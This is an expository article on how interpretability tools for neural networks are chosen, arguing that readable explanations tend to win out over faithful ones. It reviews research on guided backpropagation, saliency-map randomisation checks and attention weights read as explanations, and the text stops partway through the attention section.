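# How choosing interpretability tools for readable output favours plausibility over faithfulness

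## What plausible and faithful mean, and how tools get chosen

An interpretability tool is a method for explaining how a neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable values (the weights), adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. Developers design a training process that sets the weights, adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are good. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need not understand the resulting mechanisms, and almost never do. A bank or a hospital may still want to know why a network gave a particular answer, and interpretability tools are meant to explain this.

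### What a tool takes in and gives out

Most tools start from a trained network and an input, such as a photograph or a sentence. Many also read the network's activations, which are the numbers, or vectors of numbers, that parts of the network compute for that input. A neuron is a single unit of the network, with one activation value for each position in the input, such as each word of a sentence. If a neuron has high activations on pictures of dogs and low ones on everything else, a researcher might guess that it detects dogs.

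The gradient ∂f(x)/∂x measures how fast a quantity f, such as a network's score for "dog", changes when each part of the input x changes slightly. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, computed gradients for a network that classifies sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of acoustic energy over time and frequency. The gradient of the sixth layer's activations highlighted events in the middle and high frequencies, where a small change to the spectrogram would have altered that layer most.

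Besides observing activations and gradients, researchers can run an experiment called an intervention, in which they change an input or an activation to see whether the output changes as an explanation predicts. They can set an activation to zero, replace it with its average, or swap in the activation from a different input. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of saving activations from the prompt "the capital of Italy is" and inserting them into a run on "the capital of France is". If the output moves from Paris towards Rome, the inserted activation carries information about the country. The swap cannot reveal what the two prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Cirillo and colleagues did the same with sounds. They fed their network a recording of rain, but replaced the activation of one module in its first block with the activation saved from a recording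 of a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network changed its prediction.

The output a person sees is usually much simpler than the numbers behind it. It may be a heat map over a photograph, a ranked list of input features, a short label for a neuron, or a paragraph of prose. Somebody had to decide how to reduce a great many numbers to that form, and there is more than one way to do it.

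### Plausibility, faithfulness and legibility

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguished two aims a designer might have. A descriptive explanation matches the underlying model as closely as its form allows, while a persuasive explanation matches it less closely in order to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or expectations. Herman did not use "persuasive" purely as a criticism, since the term also covers cutting a decision tree from forty levels to ten so that a person can follow it.

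The now-common terms "plausibility" and "faithfulness" come from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which credits Herman among others. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to its readers. Faithfulness is how accurately it describes the computation that produced the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg complained that many authors conflate the two, and that most do not name the property they are evaluating.

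They also mention readability, which recent work more often calls legibility, as a separate quality. It is how easily a person can understand a tool's output, whether or not that output is true of the model. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) give a legibility score from 0 to 4 to the reasoning text that language models write before an answer. Under their rubric, a text can count as legible even if it is confused or uninformative about the model's final output. When they removed paragraphs from good reasoning texts, the score for including all the needed steps fell, but legibility often stayed high.

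An invented example shows how one of the three properties can be present without the others. Suppose a bank trains a model on its past lending decisions, and the model approves or refuses applicants based only on their postcode. It refuses an applicant who earns £24,000 a year, and the bank asks for an explanation.

| Explanation of the refusal | Legible? | Plausible to a loan officer? | Faithful? |
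|---|---|---|---|
| "Income too low" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Postcode" | Yes | Less so | Yes |
| A printout of every calculation in the model | No | No | Yes |

An intervention shows that the income explanation is unfaithful. When the applicant's income is raised to £90,000 and the postcode stays the same, the model still refuses. Without that check, the officer could go on believing the explanation for a long time, because incomes differ between neighbourhoods and "income too low" would fit most of the refusals the officer sees. Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar point about a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning, one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

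Faithfulness also comes in degrees. If the bank's model gave postcode 90% of the weight and income 10%, "postcode" would be a mostly faithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation simplifies, so every method will go wrong on some inputs, and that a strictly faithful method is a "unicorn". They propose asking how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on a recent tool that describes activations in prose, adopts their definitions and their graded view.

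### Why a reader cannot see faithfulness

The loan example specifies the model's rule, but nobody knows the rule a real network follows. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, people cannot write down the correct explanations for a tool to learn from. They can only compare an explanation with their own idea of how the task should be done, which measures plausibility.

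Testing whether people do better work with a tool does not show whether the tool is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would trust the model when it was right and perform better. The highlights would still have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

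Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, and Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions underneath the tests they reviewed:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so the explanations should be similar too.
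- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. Deleting the parts that an explanation marks as important should then change the decision.

They leave open whether the assumptions hold, and observe that researchers mostly use them to show that a method is unfaithful. Six years later, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

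Close reading is a poor substitute for such tests. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) compares two steps from a language model's solution to a geometry problem. The model checks itself for a mistake in both steps, and their wording makes them look equally important. Du and colleagues restarted the model many times from each point and counted how often it reached its original answer. One step made no difference, while the other raised the probability of reaching that answer from about 52% to about 94%. Capable language models asked to pick out the important steps from the text did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements.

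A convincing explanation can also change a verdict that was correct without it. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 AI models graded answers with and without explanations. A plausible explanation made them reject wrong answers 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points less often. Judges accepted 36–39% of the answers they had labelled "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when the added text did not support the answer. These judges were models, so the figures do not apply directly to human readers, but researchers increasingly use such models to grade explanations.

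The opposite mistake is to reject an explanation because it looks wrong, when it may accurately describe a model that reasons badly. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A heat map centred on the fingers would look like a tool's error, but it would describe such a model correctly and be more useful to the developer than a tidy outline of the fish. An explanation can also look wrong because the model's method is sound but strange. One small network learned to do modular addition (the kind used on a clock face) with Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves, where a person would simply carry. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a test set for written reasoning, tells its human annotators to count reasoning as faithful even if some steps contain factual or logical errors. But an odd explanation isn't necessarily faithful.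 A bad tool could also produce a heat map centred on the fingers, and the developer can't rule that out just by studying the map more closely.

### Three ways to reward legibility

Selection pressure here means that authors, reviewers, users or training objectives tend to favour tools with a certain property. It can promote legible output because people pick tools by eye, because a metric scores resemblance to human judgement, or because a tool's design makes its output readable from the start.

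*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) tested how people choose between explanation methods. The researchers trained a network to predict from seven facts, such as age, race and number of earlier crimes, whether an existing algorithm would rate a defendant as likely to reoffend. They showed 25 participants, 13 from academia and 12 from industry, pairs of explanations in which two methods had scored the same facts for the same prediction. When participants thought the two explanations disagreed, the researchers asked which one they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP, which works by perturbing the input, 66.7% of the time, and Gradient×Input, which multiplies each input value by its gradient, 7.0% of the time.

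In 32% of cases, participants chose an explanation because it matched their intuition better. In 33%, they cited the method's theory or how recent it was, and in 23% they said that certain methods suit tabular data. One remark about intuition was that Gradient×Input had marked only age and race as important. If the network did rely on age and race, that explanation was faithful, however uncomfortable, but the participants had no way to know. Fourteen people in this small sample had met such disagreements at work. Half of them used personal rules of thumb to decide, such as which explanation was easier to understand, and only two proposed measuring fidelity (another word for faithfulness).

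Researchers can also choose a tool by its score on a metric. They ask people to mark the words or image regions that justify an answer, then score the tool by how much its output overlaps with those marks. A common score is intersection over union, which divides what both the tool and the annotators marked by what either marked. In the loan case, if annotators mark income and existing debts, an explanation that lists those two facts scores 2/2 = 1, while the correct explanation, which lists only the postcode, scores 0/3 = 0.

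*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) argues that explainable AI (XAI) tools shouldn't be judged against human marks, because a tool is supposed to reveal the model's decision process, not a person's. Its example is a classifier that tells bees from flies using the flower in the image. A heat map highlighting the flower scores badly against human marks, but with a line of text naming the flower, it lets a person understand exactly how the classifier decided. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

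Judging explanations by their overlap with human marks is defensible because those marks are available and the model's true reasoning is not. Overlap will also roughly track faithfulness where a model uses the same evidence as people, but whether the model does so in a given case is uncertain. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested training methods meant to make image classifiers rely on the proper evidence. Two of them improved plausibility more consistently than fidelity, and another could make a classifier more robust while lowering fidelity. The study concludes that fidelity cannot be inferred from plausibility.

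Readability can influence a tool even earlier, while the developer is building it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a component that learns from explanations people wrote and then writes explanations of a model's decisions. Trained on loan officers' letters, it would produce "income too low" for refusal after refusal, and nothing in its training would compare that with what the model did. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) raise the same problem with language models that explain their own answers. Such models learn to sound like a person reasoning, first from human writing and then from people's ratings of their responses. They add that demand for user-friendly products also encourages this. They base their argument on how training works, not on an experiment that varied the training. Even without the ratings, a language model can write fluent prose before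 anyone trains it to explain anything, so fluent explanations are not evidence that it has learned to explain.

Readable output can also be faithful. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that training a model for faithfulness alone, as judged by how far its answers depended on its written reasoning, also raised its legibility score by 1.5 points on average. This result does not show that training for legibility would improve faithfulness.

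Herman worried in 2017 that the preference could reinforce itself. If researchers evaluate tools on human users, explanations that match the users' expectations score well even when those expectations are wrong. The best-scoring tools get published, and other researchers copy them without knowing why they scored well. Herman offered this as an argument, without data. The argument can be extended to metrics and training, which gives the thesis that choosing interpretability tools for readable output favours plausibility over faithfulness, because people can see whether an explanation convinces them but not whether it is true of the network. Tools with convincing output would then spread, and researchers would find out how accurate they were only later, through tests that did not depend on how the output looked.

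## Guided backpropagation and the preference for sharp images

A saliency map marks how much each pixel of an image supposedly matters to a network's output. The simplest way to make one is to compute the gradient of a class score, such as the score for "cat", with respect to every pixel, and draw the pixels with large gradients brightly. The result is usually too speckled to read easily. Guided backpropagation changes one step of the calculation and produces a recognisable drawing of the cat. The method became popular, but in 2018 two groups showed that much of the drawing comes from the photograph, and that it can look the same for a different class or an untrained network. Other researchers have since disputed parts of that finding.

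### Three rules for passing a signal back

Most of the classifiers in these studies are convolutional networks, which compare small patches of an image with grids of weights called filters. The sum of a patch's pixel values, y, calculated using the filter's weights, is high when the patch resembles the filter. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then outputs y if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Later layers process the outputs of earlier layers in much the same way, and the last layer produces one score per class, called a logit.

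Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from a logit to the pixels. At each ReLU it arrives with a number R, which is how fast the logit would change if the unit's output rose slightly. The three methods differ in what they pass further down:

- The plain gradient passes R on if y is positive, and otherwise passes 0. When y is negative, a slight change leaves the unit's output at 0, so it cannot affect the logit.
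- DeconvNet, which Zeiler and Fergus published in 2014, passes R on if R is positive, whatever y was.
- Guided backpropagation passes R on only if both y and R are positive.

Here is what the rules do to four invented units:

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input y | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Arriving signal R | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Plain gradient passes on | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
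| DeconvNet passes on | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation passes on | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the plain rule gives the true gradient. Unit C was active and lowered the logit, so its plain gradient is −0.4, but guided backpropagation sets that value to zero. This also removes some evidence in favour of the class. If brightening a pixel would reduce unit C's activity, it would raise the logit through C, but the guided map cannot show that effect.

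### Why the rule changed

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation near the end of *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), a paper on whether image classifiers need max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring activations. They built networks without it, found that accuracy held up, and then tried to see what the units in the higher layers had learned.

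DeconvNet was the obvious tool, but it relied on max-pooling. It recorded the position of each maximum on the forward pass and used those positions on the backward pass to put detail in the right place. Without them, it gave usable pictures for the first three layers, but Springenberg and colleagues wrote that for higher layers it "fails to produce sharp, recognizable, image structure". Their explanation was that a unit high in the network responds to many different patterns, so no single picture can represent it, and a reconstruction has to use information from a particular image. Guided backpropagation gets that information from the pattern of active ReLUs on the forward pass.

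They then compared the three methods by eye. To give DeconvNet a fair chance, they added max-pooling to their trained network and also tried a network trained with pooling from the start. Guided backpropagation gave the cleaner pictures both times. They did not test whether the pictures matched what the units computed.

This was a reasonable way to choose for their purpose, because they wanted to recognise the pattern that excites a unit, and a blurred picture doesn't help with that. They also stated that guided backpropagation does not compute a true gradient. But they made maps for the final layer of class scores too, which made it easy to start reading a map as the reason for a decision. Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019) used guided maps to answer the question in their title, *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* Another group built the method into a system that finds shadows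 in ultrasound scans.

### Why a random network gives back the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what the guided rule does in a network that has learned nothing. Their network has one layer of filters, a ReLU and an output layer. Every weight is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c. The logit for class k is

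f_k(x) = Σ_j Σ_i v_ij · max(0, w_i · y_j)

where y_j is the j-th patch of the image x, w_i is the i-th filter, and v_ij is the output weight that connects that filter and patch to class k. If a saliency map showed what the network had learned, the map for this network would be noise. Nie and colleagues proved that with enough filters the guided map is approximately x, the input image itself.

The proof can be followed for a single patch y. About half of the random filters have a positive product with y, and only these are active. Each active filter has a part that points along y and a part that points sideways. The sideways parts cancel in the average, because for every filter that leans one way another is equally likely to lean the opposite way. The parts along y are all positive, since that is what made the filters active, so they add up. The average, with inactive filters counted as zero,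 is

c/√(2π) · y/‖y‖

which is a scaled copy of the patch.

Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive output weights, and the average of max(0, v) is also c/√(2π). Output weights and filters are independent, so the two averages multiply to give c²/(2π) · y/‖y‖. With c = 1, every patch contributes a copy of itself scaled to a length of about 0.16. If the patches have similar lengths, adding the copies back in their original places gives an image proportional to the original. The result doesn't depend on the class k, because the output weights for every class have the same average.

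The plain gradient keeps output weights of both signs, and their average is 0. Half the copies of the patch are added and half are subtracted, so they cancel and leave noise. DeconvNet keeps only positive output weights but includes inactive filters, and the average of all the filters is 0, so it also produces noise. Adding max-pooling lets DeconvNet recover the image, because pooling mostly selects active units, whose filters line up with the patch.

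Small filters make the image easy to recover. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has only 27 weights, and Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of 1,000 such filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1. When they gave each hidden unit the whole image instead of a patch, even 70,000 units produced a worse picture than 64 small filters.

The theorem does not cover trained networks, so they offer a looser argument for those. Trained filters in the first layer mostly respond to edges, so a patch of plain wall activates few of them and fades from the map. Higher layers remove more patches. The map is then a copy of the photograph with some of the background missing, which they call partial image recovery.

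### Nearly the same map for every class

Nie and colleagues compared guided backpropagation with the plain gradient on VGG-16, a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. For a picture of a tabby cat, they drew maps for the highest logit and for several others picked at random. The plain gradient map changed greatly from class to class, while the guided map stayed almost the same. Across 10,000 images, the distance between the maps for two random classes was much larger with the plain gradient.

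The large distances do not prove that the plain gradient follows the class, because they were also large in an untrained VGG-16, where the maps are noise and unrelated noise images are far apart. The small distances for guided backpropagation are a clearer problem, because a map that looks much the same for "tabby" and for a random other class cannot explain why the network preferred "tabby".

In another test they altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that a person would barely notice, but the change made VGG-16 label it "busby", a tall fur hat. The guided map hardly changed. They also gave random weights to VGG-16's final layers, which combine the evidence into class scores, while keeping its trained convolutional layers. The guided map looked almost the same as the fully trained network's.

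The trained filters did affect the map, however. Guided backpropagation removed more of the background than a simple edge detector that subtracts from each pixel the one to its left. When only the first convolutional layer had random weights, the map became blurry.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of the same suspicion that can be run on any explanation method. Both compare a trained network's map of an image with the map of that image from a network that lacks something the map should depend on.

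The weight test replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, working from the output down to the input, and redrew the map at each stage. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier. The test also covered small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). A variant randomised one layer at a time.

In the label test, a new network trained on images with shuffled labels until it reproduced more than 95% of those labels. Such a network can only memorise, and it does no better than guessing on new images. The test covered only the digits and the clothing.

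They scored the similarity of two maps in four ways. Two were rank correlations, which measure how similarly the maps rank the pixels by importance, one using signed pixel values and the other ignoring the signs. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth score compares the directions of their edges.

| Method | With random weights | With shuffled labels |
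|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changed | Changed |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, with more disconnected regions |
| Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input | Object still visible, signs scrambled | Object still visible, signs changed |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but most of the digit still marked |

Grad-CAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer to weight that layer's activations, which gives a coarse patch instead of fine lines. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies the result by the image. In tests by Adebayo and colleagues, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, while guided backpropagation and a hybrid that multiplies it by Grad-CAM failed. But on SSIM, one of the scores they used, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar as those of the two methods that failed.

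The guided map of a bird stayed the same even when every weight in Inception v3 was random. The group also tested a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, and described its guided maps as "virtually indistinguishable" from those of an untrained copy. A radiologist would see the outlines of bones in such a map and might conclude that the network was using the right parts of the X-ray, but would have the same reason to trust the untrained copy. The label test gives weaker evidence, because the guided maps did change there.

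"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also ran an edge detector on the same photographs. The detector uses no network or training, yet its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. The paper used a network with a single 3-by-3 filter to explain why edges appear. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. The same ones are active throughout a patch of clear sky, so the gradient there is uniform. The pattern changes at the border of a wing, so a line appears there whatever the filter has learned. People expect a bird classifier to attend to the bird's outline, so they easily mistake that line for an explanation.

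Adebayo and colleagues wrote that visual appeal had often guided proposals for saliency methods, and that judging by eye can favour compelling pictures that are insensitive to the model. Their experiments support the claim about judging by eye, but they did not measure how often researchers had chosen a method by eye.

### Was the choice of images to blame?

Itazuri and colleagues could not reproduce the result of the weight test. They drew guided maps for two deeper classifiers, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, with random weights, after ordinary training, and after adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. The three kinds of map looked clearly different. They accepted that guided maps do not distinguish between classes, but this did not matter for their question of how two trained networks differ.

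Judging from the maps, adversarially trained networks ignored fine texture, such as a dog's hair, and a test without maps supported this. On photographs whose texture had been replaced, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was right 11.1% of the time and the ordinary one 6.9%, although the ordinary one was better on normal photographs. Convolutional filters detect texture, and Nie and colleagues had already found that guided maps depend on the trained filters.

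Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the images used in the weight test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a network with random weights may still respond to it, and the correct map for a trained network highlights it too. The two networks' maps can therefore match even if the method works perfectly. ImageNet photographs, which tend to show one centred object, may cause the same problem.

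They stated the objection in the language of causal inference. The choice of task affects both what the network learns and which images the researchers draw maps for, so it confounds the comparison. To remove the confounding, they average over the tasks t that an image x could belong to:

Λ(x) = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

S is the map, M_t is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a network with random weights. The original test used only the usual task for each set of images.

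Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the right map could not simply be "the object":

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to spot which ones were incomplete. For a complete digit, its guided map clearly differed from a random network's.
- They added a rectangle or a hollow circle to some digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. Each network's guided map highlighted the object it needed.
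- They put two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name the one from a fixed list that included espresso. Its guided map covered the espresso, while the maps from a random network and from one without the extra training covered both.

Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed all of these. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the randomisation test gives no reason to prefer one over the other, and that a properly designed version may be too easy to pass to be very useful.

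Their experiments refute the claim that guided maps never depend on what a network has learned. However, the evidence consists of example pictures without similarity scores and covers only the weight test. The experiments show that the method can respond to training on tasks built for the purpose, but not that it does so for an ordinary classifier. They also didn't include maps of two different classes from the same network, so they don't challenge the finding about the tabby cat.

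### Was the score to blame?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that guided backpropagation did badly when they randomised weights but well when they covered up the parts of an image that it marked as important. The occlusion test used 1,000 ImageNet images and blurred the 30 regions that each method rated highest, one after another. The class score should fall quickly if those regions matter, and it fell faster for guided backpropagation than for the plain gradient, Gradient×Input or Integrated Gradients.

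One cause they found is that the randomisation test rewards noise. SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C₂ is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C₂ is 0.01. If the map does not change, the covariance is 1 and the factor is 1. If the covariance drops to 0.5, the factor is about 0.5. If a method outputs fresh random noise each time, the covariance is 0 and the factor is about 0.005, the best possible result on a test that looks for change. Binder and colleagues proved that rank correlation has the same weakness. The calibration that Adebayo's group ran fits this: a gradient map compared with pure noise scored within 0.002 of zero on all four measures.

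Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, which may partly explain the plain gradient's good result. The passes in the 2018 table are therefore weaker evidence, but this does not improve the case for guided backpropagation, because noise cannot make two maps look alike.

A second argument does defend the methods that failed the randomisation test. When researchers randomise a network from the top down, the lower layers stay intact for most of the test. A patch of lake that activates nothing in those layers cannot affect the output, whatever the weights above them, so a faithful map should leave it blank before and after randomisation. Strongly active regions also tend to keep their influence. Binder and colleagues considered a unit with random weights that receives two groups of activations, one large and one small, where each large activation is at least K times as big as any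 small one. If the groups have the same number of activations, K is 10, and the large activations push the unit up, their formula gives at most about a 3% chance that the small ones push it up more. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations around a layer unchanged, randomising one layer may barely alter the class scores, in which case the map should barely change either.

This explains why a faithful map might change little when only the upper layers are random, but not why the maps for the bird and the bone X-rays stayed the same when the network had no trained weights left.

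A method could also do well on the occlusion test just by finding the object, because blurring the textured parts of the only object in a photograph will probably lower the object's score. An edge detector would have been a useful comparison, but the test did not include one. Binder and colleagues also acknowledge that blurred patches make images partly implausible. Several of them had helped to invent layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), another method that did poorly on the randomisation test and well on occlusion.

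They still recommend randomisation, as in the 2018 tests, to check whether a map responds to the weights at all, but not to rank the methods whose maps do.

### What survives, and how researchers check maps now

The claim that guided maps are independent of the model was too strong, since trained convolutional filters affect which parts of the image come through. But the maps still barely change with the class or with the layers that make the final decision, and none of the replies disputes the proof about random networks. The guided rule produces sharp images whether or not the network has been trained, so their sharpness is not evidence of faithfulness. A guided map may still help show which textures a network's filters pick up, especially when comparing two networks, as Itazuri's group did, but finding out why a network classified an image as "tabby" calls for another method.

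By 2026, randomisation had become a routine check on new maps, and researchers claimed less for it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy and reporting checklist, treats the weight and label tests as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be uninformative. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a method whose maps can resemble an edge detector's output, so the researchers reran it on 100 ImageNet images with all the weights randomised. The regions selected with trained and random weights had an intersection over union of only 0.042. Given the argument about noise, this shows that the method is not just an edge detector, but it does not show that its maps are right.

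The check can also lead researchers to discount a result that looks good. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, compared Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad pointed to the diseased spots on leaves more often. But after the researchers randomised the classifier's output layer, SmoothGrad's maps still had a correlation of 0.75 with the originals, against 0.39 for Grad-CAM. They concluded that SmoothGrad partly fails the check and warned readers to interpret its success at finding spots cautiously.

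Whether a saliency map passes a randomisation test can depend on the similarity score used. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.963 between a classifier's built-in saliency maps before and after randomisation, which looks like a clear failure. However, the areas that the two sets of maps marked as the most important tenth of the image overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps with no negative values tend to have a high cosine similarity whatever they highlight.

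Failing the check no longer rules a method out. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) proposes a variant of LRP and reports that its maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers of VGG-16 were given random weights. The paper cites Binder's group and treats the test as one diagnostic among several. That defence is partly reasonable, because only the top of the network was random. But these layers also made almost no difference to guided maps in 2018, and a method that ignores them will have trouble explaining why one class scored higher than another.

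Some researchers now also check whether the map changes when the input does. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers of a network and, in a separate test, shuffles the image's pixels. An edge detector would easily pass the shuffling test, so that test is useful only alongside layer randomisation.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the backward calculations themselves. It treats backpropagation as a game in which players choose routes from the output back to the pixels, and measures the distance between two networks' distributions of routes. This distance separates trained from randomised networks even where their saliency maps look alike. The paper also argues that the old criticisms matter more now, because researchers use backward calculations to correct models, steer their output and locate the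 parts responsible for a behaviour. A method that ignores the network's weights could then lead researchers to make the wrong change to a model, as well as to misunderstand it.

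## Attention weights read as explanations

An attention weight is the share that one input position receives when a model averages information across positions. The model computes these weights itself and uses them to produce its output, so they need no extra step after training, unlike guided backpropagation. If a classifier calls a film review negative and gives most of its weight to the word "waste", the weights seem to show the reason directly. In 2019 several groups tested this interpretation. They found that large weights often fell on words that made little difference to the output, but they disagreed about how much the tests proved.

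### From scores to a weighted sum

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, used attention to fix a problem in machine translation. Earlier networks compressed the whole source sentence into one vector, and their translations got worse as sentences grew longer. The new network kept one vector, h_j, for each source word j. It combined these vectors afresh for every word of the translation:

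1. It computed a score e_j for each source word, which was high if the word seemed relevant to the next word of the translation.
2. It turned the scores into weights with the softmax function, α_j = exp(e_j) / Σ_k exp(e_k). The weights are positive and add up to 1.
3. It multiplied each vector by its weight and added up the results, c = Σ_j α_j h_j.

If two source words have scores of 2.2 and 0, the exponentials are about 9 and 1, so the weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

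Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, repeat this calculation in every layer, in parallel units called heads. A head computes a query vector for the position it is updating, and a key vector and a value vector for every position it can draw on. It multiplies the query by each key to get the scores, then adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

A value vector can be large or small whatever its weight, and its effect on the sum depends on both:

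| | Weight | Size of value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Second word | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |

A heat map of these weights would highlight the first word nine times as strongly as the second, even though the second contributes more than five times as much.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found the same pattern when they ran BERT, a widely used transformer, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT gives large weights to the marker that separates two paragraphs, yet earlier researchers had noticed that changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker's vectors tend to be small where its weights are large (rank correlation −0.69), so the marker contributes little. BERT also reduces the influence of common words through the size of their vectors. Rarer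 words had larger vectors (correlation 0.75), but a word's rarity had almost no relation to its weight (0.06), so a map of the weights alone would not show this effect.

### Why the heat maps appealed

Bahdanau's group drew their attention weights as a grid, with English words along one side, French words along the other, and brighter squares for larger weights. Most of the bright squares lay on the diagonal because the two languages mostly share a word order. For "European Economic Area", the network put its weight on "Area" when it produced "zone", then worked backwards through the other two words. The group picked three of their four examples at random and wrote that the alignments "agree well with our intuition".

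Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, did the same for image captions. Their network divided a photograph into a grid of 14 by 14 locations and computed a new set of weights for each word of the caption. To display the weights, they enlarged the grid by a factor of 16 and blurred it, producing soft patches of light over a dog or a frisbee. They reported that the patches matched human intuition "very strongly" and helped them see why the network had made certain mistakes. The pattern came partly from a penalty they had added during training to improve the captions, which encouraged the network to spread its weight evenly across the image over the course of a caption.

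The heat maps were a by-product of attention, which both groups adopted for other reasons. In translation networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8. The weights add up to one, so they are easy to read as percentages, and they are often highest where a person would expect. Both groups judged the maps by eye and did not test whether the highlighted words or regions caused the output.

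The practice of reading attention weights as explanations spread quickly. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) cited half a dozen papers that claimed attention made models interpretable. They added that one of them had made the claim himself, and they could find no formal test of it.

### Changing the weights and erasing the words

Jain and Wallace trained classifiers and question-answering networks on film reviews, news, tweets and hospital notes, among other texts. Most of the networks had a BiLSTM encoder, which reads the text in both directions and gives each word a vector that also reflects the words around it. An attention layer then averaged the vectors.

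Jain and Wallace first compared how attention weights and gradients rank words. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged between 0.08 and 0.47 depending on the dataset and class. Comparing attention with the effect of deleting one word at a time gave similarly weak results. They didn't treat gradients or deletion as the truth, but these two measures generally agreed better with each other than attention did with either. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the average agreement between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

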